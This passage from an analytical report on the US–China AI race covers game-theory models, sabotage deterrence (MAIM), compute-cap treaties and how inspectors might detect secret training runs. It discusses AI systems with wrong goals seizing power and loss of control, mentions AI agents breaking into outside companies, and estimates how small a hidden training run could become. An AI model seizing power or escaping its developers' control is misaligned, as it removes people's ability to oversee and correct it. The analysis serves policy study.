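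Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt the decisive advantage for a different reason. If AI developed through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. A country would therefore gain little from finishing first unless its lead was very large. Theft, sabotage and the copying of published models all tend to keep leads small. AI that rapidly improved itself could create a large lead, but that kind of progress would also be the hardest to control.

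### How haste makes control harder

Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence could beat any army, losing control of it would be more likely as well as more dangerous. A system with such a decisive advantage would have to be far ahead of every other AI in the world, including those only slightly older, which suggests a period of extremely fast improvement. Methods that controlled last month's model might fail on this month's, and engineers would have very little time to invent new ones.

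This is plausible, but a state's military advantage comes from more than its AI. As Fearon stresses, new weapons need factories, trained crews and thousands of small decisions. An escaped system would not have these unless somebody had already given it control of them. A government in a race would have a strong motive to hand over that control, because it could not win a war with a superintelligence confined to a laboratory.

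Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain how racing undermines safety work. In this model, development is safe as long as the level of capability that developers know how to handle safely stays above the level they have reached. Much safety research consists of measuring these two levels, for instance by testing whether an AI system deceives people or could help someone build a weapon. These measurements are useful only if the developer is prepared to stop when the results are bad, so a country that refuses to slow down loses much of the benefit of its own safety research.

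If AI develops twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to study each level of capability before the next one replaces it. Advocates of racing answer that better AI will do much of the safety research itself, which was OpenAI's plan in 2023. If AI made safety research twice as fast too, researchers would get just as much done in half the time. But the same AI could also help make the next model more powerful, and developers in a close race would be tempted to use nearly all of it for that.

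Even a complete solution to the problem of control would leave other dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five that could each kill 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- AI systems with the wrong goals take power.
- A person or small group uses obedient AI to take over.
- A state starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
- One disruption after another weakens society until it collapses.
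- People hand more and more decisions to AI, because those who don't fall behind, until nobody is really in charge.

Better technical methods would remove only the danger of AI with the wrong goals. Suppose there were five dangers, each with an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 23%, and solving the technical problem would lower it only to about 19%. The other dangers call for laws, treaties and institutional changes, which AI research speeds up much less because having more chips doesn't make legislatures debate faster.

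The five risks aren't fully independent, however. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that reducing one may even increase another, since an AI that reliably obeys its owner is also a better tool for a dictator. Katzke and Futerman run into the same difficulty when they discuss domestic power. They point out that democracies want soldiers to refuse illegal orders, and that a superintelligence would likewise need principles that override its operators' instructions. But a system that can refuse its operators on principle is harder to correct if it has learned the wrong principles. Designers would have to balance these dangers, which would be harder in a secret, hurried programme.

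A controlled American superintelligence could destroy American democracy, but would not necessarily do so, and some people may reasonably think the United States has a better chance than China of keeping such power in check. The danger at home makes an American victory less attractive, but it would still not be as bad as a Chinese one.

### When racing is the better gamble

A simple sum can show how these judgments combine. Count extinction as a harm of 1 and a safe American victory as a harm of 0, and define four quantities:

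- *p* is the chance of a catastrophe if the United States races.
- *r* is the chance that China builds superintelligence if the United States holds back.
- *q* is the chance that China's superintelligence then causes a catastrophe.
- *L* is how bad a Chinese victory without a catastrophe would be, as a fraction of extinction.

The expected harm of racing is *p*. If the United States holds back, China builds the system with probability *r*. A Chinese system leads to catastrophe with probability *q* and to Chinese dominance otherwise. If catastrophe counts as a harm of 1 and Chinese dominance as a harm of *L*, the expected harm of holding back is *r*[*q* + (1 − *q*)*L*]. Racing looks better when *p* is smaller than this.

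The table starts with Katzke and Futerman's example of the American leaders, in which *p* is 10% and *r* is 20%. It then varies *L* and *r*, keeping *p* at 10% and setting *q* to 10% too. The last column adds an assumption the formula leaves out, that China still has a 30% chance of winning if the United States races and no catastrophe happens.

| Case | Harm of holding back | Harm of racing | Harm of racing if China may still win |
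|---|---|---|---|
| China unlikely to build it (*r* = 0.2), its victory as bad as extinction (*L* = 1) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| China unlikely to build it (*r* = 0.2), its victory much less bad (*L* = 0.3) | 0.074 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| China very likely to build it (*r* = 0.9), its victory much less bad (*L* = 0.3) | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

On the basic formula, racing is better in the top and bottom rows, and holding back is better in the middle one. So people who agree about the technical risk can disagree about racing because they feel differently about Chinese rule. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton on the possibility that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere. He said it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance, so his *L* was evidently well below 1.

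People can also disagree because they make different guesses about how likely China is to go ahead anyway. If *L* is 0.3, racing becomes the better choice once that chance passes 27%, so evidence about Chinese intentions matters a great deal.

The last column reverses the top row. Leaders who think Chinese dominance is as bad as extinction have the most to lose from a failed race, so they should race only if they are nearly sure to win. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice if the chance of losing is above about 11%. A race could easily create that much risk by provoking China into an all-out effort. Rendall and colleagues put the risk of being overtaken first among their three dangers, and it weakens the case for racing most here.

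The bottom row is a much harder case for opponents of racing. If China is 90% likely to build superintelligence whatever happens, one-sided restraint mostly gives up the chance of winning. Restraint becomes the better choice only if racing raises the risk of catastrophe from 10% to more than 33%. If Fearon's arguments persuaded someone to put *L* at only 0.05, a rise to just over 13% would be enough to favor restraint.

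Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if its rival will race regardless. They think the case is unrealistic, because a country's conduct affects what its rival does. They have a point, but the effect has to be large. In the bottom row, American restraint would need to lower China's chance of building the system from 90% to 27%. If the United States has a 30% chance of losing the race, a drop to 49% would be enough.

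Some of the other things the formula leaves out count against racing. A 10% chance of a war half as bad as extinction would add as much as 0.05 to the harm of racing. If a safe American victory were a tenth as bad as extinction because of the damage to democracy, that would add 0.09. Restraint could also reduce *q*, because a China that felt less hurried might be more careful, and American researchers could share what they had learned about safety. Rendall and colleagues observe that although one careless state can cause a disaster for everyone, one state that solves the problem of control can share the solution with the others, who would have good reason to use it.

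The formula also leaves out considerations that would strengthen the case for racing. It assigns no loss to a world without superintelligence, though a safe superintelligence might cure diseases and make people much richer. With delay, some people alive today would miss those benefits. The formula also ignores other developers. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few had resources close to those of the leading companies, but if others could eventually catch up, restraint by two governments would delay superintelligence by less.

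Governments can also prepare to withstand advances in AI without trying to win the race or slow it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States try to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter new military uses of AI, so that it could avoid disaster whichever way the technology developed. In the formula, this mainly reduces *L*, because a country that can withstand a rival's lead has less to fear from coming second, but it does little about loss of control.

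### The two games in numbers

People often sum up the case for racing as "if we don't build it, they will". *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that this argument has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, but disputes that the dilemma fits the AI race.

Katzke and Futerman, who see a trust dilemma instead, illustrate it with payoffs of 10 for each side if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, one side gets 2 and the other 0. The 2 must belong to the lone racer, because they write that a state should race if its rival races. But their printed table, read in the usual way with the row player's payoff first, gives the 2 to the state that holds back alone. Holding back would then be best whatever the other side did, and there would be no dilemma.

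How much trust restraint requires depends on *W*, the payoff for racing alone. Let *k* be the probability that the other side holds back. A state expects a payoff of 10*k* if it holds back and *Wk* + (1 − *k*) if it races, so holding back is at least as good when *k* is 1/(11 − *W*) or more.

| Payoff for racing alone (*W*) | How likely the other side's restraint must be |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 5 | 17% |
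| 8 | 33% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 10 | 100% |
| More than 10 | Restraint never pays |

Katzke and Futerman conclude that even far from perfect checks on an agreement could make cooperation possible. With their numbers, an 11% chance that China is complying would be enough. But they set the payoff for racing alone at 2 because they think the lone racer will probably suffer a war, a loss of control or a coup. A government that expects to avoid all three might set it at 9, and would then want at least even odds that its rival was complying. A government that set it at 12 would cheat on any agreement it expected the other side to keep.

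Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum move between the two games in steps. They start with the advocates' ranking, in which racing alone is worth 4, joint restraint 3, joint racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They lower joint racing to 1 because of the added dangers, then racing alone to 3 because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. Racing alone is now worth the same as joint restraint, and they say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it still never does worse than holding back and does better if the rival races, so a state would be indifferent only if it were certain that its rival would hold back. For the argument to work, racing alone must be worth less than 3. The dangers they describe could lower it that far, since most of them threaten a lone racer too.

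Despite its title, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND report by Abraham and colleagues, uses a model that allows for both games. Getting AGI first is worth *A* and getting it second is worth *B*. If both countries accelerate or neither does, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. Acceleration by either country imposes a loss *c* on both, which represents all the shared dangers.

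Suppose that being first is worth 100, being second is worth 40, and a careful country has a 20% chance of beating a hasty one. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%. Because first place is worth 60 more than second, that 30-point increase is worth 18. If the shared harm is below 18, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 18, each prefers to be careful as long as the other is, which is the game Katzke and Futerman describe. To choose care, a country must then believe that the chance of the other being careful is at least 18 divided by the harm, which is 50% for a harm of 36 and only 10% for a harm of 180.

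The two papers therefore agree on the structure of the game and differ over how large the shared danger is compared with the prize. Earlier models of AI races depended on much the same ratio, which they called enmity. Convincing both governments that the danger is large might make cooperation easier, but giving the game a different name doesn't.

Mutual restraint would require both countries to judge the cost high enough to prefer it. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries see the same risks, which they acknowledge is a limitation. If Washington put the cost at 10 and Beijing at 36, Washington would race whatever Beijing did. Beijing, knowing this, would race too, even though it would have preferred mutual restraint.

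They also assume that the danger is just as great when one country races as when both do. A country whose rival is already racing then adds no danger by joining in, so it always should. But in the example above, if a second racer would add more than 18 to the loss, the country would do better to hold back even if its rival were certain to race. A second racer might well add that much, because two hurried programmes give two chances of an accident, and each makes the other hurry more.

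In another version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and each can punish the other for cheating by racing from then on. Suppose the shared cost is only 10, so that a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, and that before AGI arrives, a round of joint restraint earns each country 1 more than a round of joint racing, while a round of racing alone earns 3 more. By the model's formula, restraint then lasts as long as the chance of AGI arriving in the next round is below about 53%. Above that, a country that cheats has a good chance of reaching AGI before any punishment begins. Cooperation is therefore easiest while AGI seems far away, which is also when governments are least worried about it. It also requires each country to be able to detect the other's cheating.

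### Has rivalry weakened safety rules?

All these arguments assume that racing makes people less careful. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri looks for signs of this in politics. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race.

In 2025, President Trump treated AI safeguards as threats to American technological leadership, and Vice President J.D. Vance told the Paris summit that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without it. Companies made the same argument. OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the company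 used the race with China to argue against restrictions on copyrighted material, which has little to do with preventing catastrophes.

Trump was still arguing for the race in September 2026, when he declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and rejected the company heads' call to slow down. Rendall and colleagues count his administration among the critics of regulation who warn of losing ground to competitors.

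These cases show that politicians use the rivalry to argue against rules. It is harder to show that the rivalry caused the outcomes. Congress never enacted the ban on state laws, so the argument failed in the most dramatic example. Trump's refusal in September prevented a new restriction but removed no existing one. Many politicians who cite China dislike regulation in general and might have opposed these rules anyway. In early 2025 the administration's cost-cutting drive targeted recently hired federal staff, including some who worked on AI safety. That may have weakened oversight more than any speech about China, but it was part of a general attempt to shrink the government.

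Rivalry doesn't always prevent governments from regulating AI, though it may weaken the rules they adopt. The European Union passed a broad AI law in 2024, and China, often cited as the reason for American haste, had three binding AI regulations by January 2025.

Abiri also argues that giving up safety rules fails even as a strategy for winning. It makes sense only if a lead lasts, if rules seriously slow companies down, and if the added speed helps national security more than the loss of rules harms it. Abiri doubts that a lead would last, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The shrinking gap undermines the promise that a few years without rules would bring permanent safety, though an advocate of racing could conclude that the United States has to move faster because China is so close.

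On how rules affect competitiveness, Abiri relies partly on research into environmental regulation, which generally finds small effects and sometimes a boost to innovation. This evidence is weaker for AI, because a carmaker that spends three months meeting an emissions standard rarely loses its market, whereas AI companies a few months apart believe they could lose the lead through such a delay. Rules on reporting accidents or protecting models from theft would take much less time to meet, so competition is a poor reason to oppose them, and protection from theft would even help preserve a lead.

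The absence of a law also doesn't prove that engineers took less care. More direct evidence comes from inside companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that OpenAI broke up its main team for controlling superintelligence in 2024 and, according to press reports, had not given the team the 20% of computing power it had promised. Abraham and colleagues mention that Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI staff to work 60 hours a week to win the race to AGI. Both companies were under pressure to move fast, but their closest competitors at the time were each other and a few other American firms.

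## From 2025: sabotage threats and verified agreements as ways to restrain a race

Restraint in a trust dilemma depends on mutual trust, and the United States and China have little of it. Two kinds of proposal are meant to make restraint sensible anyway. Under the first, each country warns that it will sabotage any project that brings the other too close to superintelligence. Under the second, both accept limits and let inspectors verify compliance.

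### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a government has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival can control it, so the government will try to disable the project before the rival finishes it. A rival that expects this sabotage has less reason to attempt the project. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

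Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that the analogy is loose. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state practising MAIM acts before it is harmed. They compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM also has the more modest purpose of delaying the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can arrange something more stable.

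Sabotage would escalate in steps. A state might begin by covertly corrupting a rival's training runs, move on to open cyberattacks and then missile strikes on data centres, and finally attack targets unrelated to AI. Starting small gives the other side a chance to back down. The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. This could turn a small lead into a decisive one and would be the hardest kind of progress to control.

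Hendrycks and Khoja believe states could carry out this threat now. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that their owners can't easily put them underground. Most AI companies have poor security, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. A country could protect its projects better, but this would slow it down in the race.

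The threat of sabotage works only under four conditions, and critics doubt all of them. Each side must be able to see how far the other has got with AI. Both must recognise the point at which sabotage begins. Each must be able to do enough damage to matter, and the damage must not start a bigger war.

### Recognising the threshold in time

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that progress towards superintelligence has no event as unmistakable as a missile launch. A company can hand its research over to AI a little at a time, so that no single step seems worth a war. Strategists call this salami slicing. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this handover may have begun already, because AI engineers now rely so heavily on coding agents.

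MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, gives further reasons for doubt. Training a model to program better also makes it better at AI research, whether or not the developer intends this. Foreign spies have to judge a new model's capabilities from a distance, when even its developer can't reliably predict them and engineers can improve the model considerably after training.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that a state may miss a real breakthrough, or mistake ordinary work for one and attack without cause. False alarms could be common. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that in any year there is a 5% chance that a rival has secretly begun a recursion. Analysts detect a real one 90% of the time, but they also mistake ordinary work for one 10% of the time. Over 1,000 such years, they would raise 45 correct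 alarms and 95 false ones, so a government that attacked at every alarm would be wrong about two times in three.

Inspections would reduce both mistakes, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a rival for crossing a line if it can't tell when the rival has crossed it, and under this plan it could tell only after the threat had secured inspections. The state could instead threaten something it can see, such as a factory unconnected with dangerous AI, but that would be blackmail, which states have good reason to resist.

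Abecassis also worries that a recursion might be over before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have it taking months or years. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has shut down the American power grid. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that Russia doesn't know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but is still more cautious than it would otherwise be.

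These examples only partly support Hendrycks and Khoja's argument. Anyone who switched off the power grid would know they had done something extreme. The managers of a laboratory where AI did 95% of the research might see this as ordinary software work, and learn only when their servers failed that Beijing objected. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that, if all other communication fails, early attacks would have to show where the line is. They also say that MAIM works even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage, since the project stops either way. An anonymous attack can stop a project, but if it looks like an accident, the victim won't learn from it where the line is.

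### What sabotage can stop

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, then at RAND, raised a simpler problem with threats of sabotage. A government loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival successfully sabotages it, so it might as well continue and hope the sabotage fails. If sabotage had a 70% chance of success, for instance, continuing would leave a 30% chance of keeping the project, while stopping would mean losing it for certain. A government would stop only if an attack would do it further harm, such as by starting a wider war, or if stopping would bring it some benefit, such as the rival's restraint.

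The chance of success might be much lower than 70%. Abecassis points out that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier copy if something goes wrong. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI. Progress slowed but never stopped, even after missile strikes. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr thinks neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without nuclear weapons.

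Delaney is less pessimistic about the attacker's chances because the chips are so concentrated. China might also plant hidden code in an American model, or just claim to have done so. American commanders might then hesitate to trust their own AI with anything important, and AI without military uses could hardly give the United States a decisive advantage. Either tactic would cost far less than bombing data centres and be much less likely to kill anyone.

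Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project. If states threaten only the riskiest methods, developers have a reason to choose less risky ones. Developers also have to spend money on protection that would otherwise go to research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who regard deterrence as promising, likewise expect it to slow AI development rather than halt it permanently. A delay would still help, because safety researchers are mainly short of time.

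But the plan requires AI projects to stay vulnerable. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), note that security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for governments to monitor and sabotage each other's projects. Delaney writes that supporters of MAIM should therefore want companies to build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and not to aim for the highest level of protection against hackers. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic recommend the opposite to preserve an American lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if companies took that advice and made their projects very hard to hack, the only threat left would be missiles.

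### A brake or a cause of war

Delaney estimates a probability for each of three steps in the case for MAIM. Delaney gives about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect that, Delaney gives about a 60% chance that it will respond with effective sabotage, and if it does, about a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25%, which Delaney treats as the chance that these threats and attacks will slow AI by at least six months.

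The same figures also allow a darker reading. Delaney counts the second step as true only if sabotage delays American AI by at least six months, and the chance of that delay is 42%. The third step divides this 42% into a 25% chance that the United States backs down and a 17% chance that it presses on or hits back. So even when sabotage causes the delay, it fails to bring the two sides to terms in about two cases out of five. These are one researcher's guesses, and many of the bad cases would stop short of war, but that failure rate would still make sabotage an unreliable way to restrain a race.

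Chinese leaders might foresee this and never attack. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might then prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and its threat would not restrain the United States. They add that Washington could encourage that choice by promising massive retaliation, hardening its data centres and concealing its AI progress. They call that strategy risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

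In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low. But they find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. MAIM is mainly about the laggard attacking the leader, and their finding suggests that the leader may be the greater danger. A plausible reason is that a state that already had AGI would have better weapons and less to fear from retaliation.

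The newsletter Import AI argues that this research presents a dilemma for people who advise governments. Leaders who fully understand how powerful AI might become may be more tempted to strike, but leaving them uninformed means hoping that AI will somehow bring stability when it arrives. The common-threat argument faces the same dilemma, because a leader who becomes convinced that a rival's AI could kill everyone has a new reason both to negotiate and to bomb a data centre.

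Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They say spies and military hackers will prepare attacks on foreign AI whether or not anyone proposes a theory like MAIM. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss their red lines, agree on steps of escalation and allow some inspection, so that the attacks are at least predictable. Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description better fits the bid for total dominance.

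They are right that the temptation would exist without the doctrine. But a government that announces in advance when it will attack also tells its rival what to hide. The rival disperses its chips and conceals its research, which makes mistaken alarms more likely. Mazarr, Rehman and Mueller predicted "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in their essay.

Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI, keep up with each other in research, watch each other closely and make their societies harder to damage. He proposes this because he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and much earlier in some fields than in others, so that no single moment will be worth a war. Frelinger and Mueller recommend resilience for similar reasons. The promise not to attack would be easy to break, though. Hiding and dispersing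 data centres, as Mazarr suggests, would also make them harder to inspect as well as harder to bomb, so a country that had done this would find it more difficult to prove later that it was keeping an agreement.

Whether sabotage can restrain a race depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. If it comes as gradually as Mazarr expects, sabotage is hardly worth the risk. If it comes within days, nobody will have time to act. Sabotage could work only if a country has months to notice what is happening and good reason to fear it. Even then, it seems much more likely to restrain a race while the attacks are covert and the projects are easy to see and disrupt. Once those projects are secret and well defended, the threat of sabotage could plausibly cause a war.

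### Moving the line back to the chips

Abecassis would solve the problem of the vague threshold by drawing the line much earlier, at the point where a state makes advanced chips or gathers them in large data centres. Outsiders can count chips, unlike degrees of autonomy. But everyone would have to wait longer for some of the benefits of AI, because the line would stop useful systems along with dangerous ones.

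States could enforce such a line by threats alone, but Barnett and Scher would much rather have an agreement. They rate a world of mutual sabotage as carrying a medium risk of losing control of AI and a high risk of war, and an agreed halt as low on both. These are the judgments of researchers who favour a halt but admit it would be difficult to carry out and isn't a complete strategy. They propose that governments first build an "Off Switch", the laws, institutions and technical means to halt advanced AI everywhere. Governments could build it while still disagreeing about whether to use it. A halt might then last decades, until researchers had good reason to believe they could continue safely.

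In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team published a full draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model. Governments would track AI chips and check how they are used. They would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI that is safe. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the terms are this strict because MIRI thinks catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Someone who puts that risk at 5% would want a much less restrictive treaty.

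*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a cap before the draft did, borrowing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The nuclear treaty let five countries keep their weapons, while the chemical one bans the same weapons for everybody. A cap on training would follow the chemical model if every country had the same limit. China would probably find that easier to accept than a deal that gave the United States special rights, though the United States would keep the better models it had already trained.

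Governments might also reach an agreement in parts. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that its writers are neither policymakers nor experts in international law, and that they expect governments to divide its provisions among several treaties. Chip registration could then start before governments agreed to ban any research. Governments often begin with the easier part, but the research ban would determine how long chip registration stayed useful.

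Katzke and Futerman have in mind a narrower ban that covers only superintelligence projects. They argue that such a project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, and that inspections have succeeded in the past under these conditions. Scher, who helped design MIRI's approach, admits in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) that telling harmless AI work from dangerous work is one of the main difficulties. Scher's view seems more realistic, because companies train their most advanced models on the same kinds of chips that serve their customers, and the model closest to superintelligence may also be the best at ordinary commercial work such as writing tax software. The amount of computation is only a rough measure of danger, but inspectors can at least measure it.

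### What inspectors could see

| Sign | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | How much computing power a country could bring together | Chips that somebody diverted before the count |
| Electricity and heat | Where a large data centre is running | Small sites, and whether a large one is training a model or serving customers |
| Data centres | With access to the machines, how much computation goes into one model | Work that a developer splits among many places |
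| Staff | That a project exists, through recruitment and whistleblowers | A small team inside an ordinary company |
| Algorithms | Very little | A better training method that a few people have written down |

The signs are more useful together, because a government that lied about its chips would also have to hide their power supply and keep their operators quiet. If a secret project employed 300 people, and each had an independent 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so that year would be about 95%. With 50 people, it would be about 40%. Real leaks aren't independent, and China punishes them harshly, so whistleblowers should supplement inspections rather than replace them.

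Hendrycks and Khoja mention two tools that would help inspectors: chips that can prove their location and AI systems that help inspect data centres. They call the early work promising. Neither tool would detect a new algorithm, which is why MIRI's draft restricts research as well as training. It would also restrict research that undermines inspection, such as methods for training a large model across many small, scattered sites. Much of this research looks like ordinary engineering, and companies have strong commercial reasons to want it.

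### How small a hidden project could become

Suppose an agreement bans any training run of 10^27 operations, and a government wants to do one secretly within a year. A chip like Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. The chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume 40% utilisation.

- One chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.
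- A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the chip performs about 1.25 × 10^22 operations in that time.
- The run therefore needs about 80,000 chips.
- At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, they use about 110 megawatts.

A site like that would be hard to hide. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the same result takes 27 times less computation after three years. The government then needs only about 3,000 chips and 4 megawatts, roughly what 3,000 American homes use. Many ordinary industrial buildings use that much.

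The table shows how much depends on the threefold rate, which is an assumption. AI systems that help with AI research could raise the rate, and a successful ban on that research would lower it, so no single figure would be a safe basis for a treaty.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips needed after three years | Power needed after three years | Time until 1,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
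| 1.5 times | 24,000 | 33 MW | 11 years |
| 2 times | 10,000 | 14 MW | 6 years |
| 3 times | 3,000 | 4 MW | 4 years |
| 5 times | 640 | 0.9 MW | 2.7 years |
| 10 times | 80 | 0.1 MW | 1.9 years |

At any of the faster rates, satellites and electricity records would detect cheating for only a few years. After that, inspectors would have to know where nearly every chip was. They would also have to start counting early, because some chips are probably missing already. American prosecutors say three people diverted servers worth $2.5 billion to China. At an assumed price of $50,000 per chip, including the rest of the server, that would be about 50,000 chips. At a threefold rate, that is nearly twice as many as a hidden run would need after one year.

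A halt lasting decades is harder still. If gains continued at threefold a year for ten years, the run would need only one or two chips, which no inspector could find. Nobody knows whether gains of that size could continue that long. If a ban on research held them to 1.5 times a year, the run would still need about 1,400 chips after ten years. MIRI's restrictions on research are therefore essential to a long agreement, even though governments would find them the hardest part to check and scientists would resent them most. Without them, an agreement based on counting chips might gain perhaps four or five years.

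Starting early gains more time. If a dangerous system would take 10^29 operations with present methods, a hidden run would need 8 million chips at first. At the threefold rate, that number would fall to 80,000 in a little over four years. Each additional factor of ten between the cap and the computation a dangerous system needs adds about two years.

A hidden run wouldn't necessarily win the race. A government that wanted AI systems to take over its research would need computing power to run a great many copies of the new model and to test new methods, and a few thousand chips might not be nearly enough. A small secret project could probably produce one dangerous model well before it could produce a decisive advantage. That delay matters a good deal if the main fear is domination, but hardly at all if it is loss of control.

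### Enforcement and states outside the agreement

A government might also break the agreement openly. If it had a million H100-class chips in regularly inspected data centres and expelled the inspectors, it could finish a run of 10^27 operations in about a month. If efficiency tripled each year, training an equally capable model would take about a day after three years. Inspectors who only check how companies use their chips would therefore give the other side very little warning. To leave time for a response, a treaty would have to limit how many chips each country kept in working order, or give other countries a way to switch them off. Either would be much more intrusive than a cap on training, and the Soviet reaction to the Baruch Plan shows how a rival may regard inspectors who can also cripple its industry.

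In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on advanced AI development and wrote that its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", as MIRI's essay on MAIM notes. Such an agreement ultimately depends on the same threat as MAIM, but it has two advantages. Everyone would know beforehand what counted as a violation, and the attack would enforce a rule that many countries had accepted, so the attacked country's allies might be slower to retaliate.

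Neither advantage would make it safe to bomb a nuclear-armed country. If Russia did not join, the members would have to rely mostly on withholding chips. The United States and China together could do this effectively as long as a dangerous project needed tens of thousands of chips. It would be much less effective once a few thousand were enough, since many countries and companies already have that many.

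Hendrycks and Khoja think that sabotage could lead to an agreement. Governments won't rush to let in foreign inspectors without a strong reason, and fear of attack might be one. Delaney also expects two states that had restrained each other by threats to want better inspection, because each would worry that the other was secretly breaking out of that restraint. The sequence is plausible, but the two countries would have to get through the period of threats without a serious mistake and leave their projects exposed when each has most reason to hide them.

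Governments can work on verification technology before a crisis. Delaney recommends such research to supporters and opponents of MAIM alike. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, examines whether the United States should build the option to slow AI development. IFP finds evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but much less certainty about how far automation would speed up AI or how dangerous that would be. It still concludes that some preparation makes sense, partly because a government without a plan may respond to public anger with a crude measure such as a broad ban on new data centres. Preparing doesn't commit a government to a halt, but it takes time. If two governments spent three years building a system to catch secret runs of 80,000 chips, the runs they had to catch would need only 3,000 chips by then, at the threefold annual rate.

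## 2026: AI incidents, calls to slow down and three US–China summits

Until 2026, arguments about how rival governments would react to a visible danger from AI had to rely on nuclear history. That year, AI agents broke into outside companies, the heads of leading American laboratories called for a slowdown, and Trump and Xi met three times. If shared danger brings rivals together, this alarm should have led the two governments to accept limits that required them to give something up.

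### The summer's incidents

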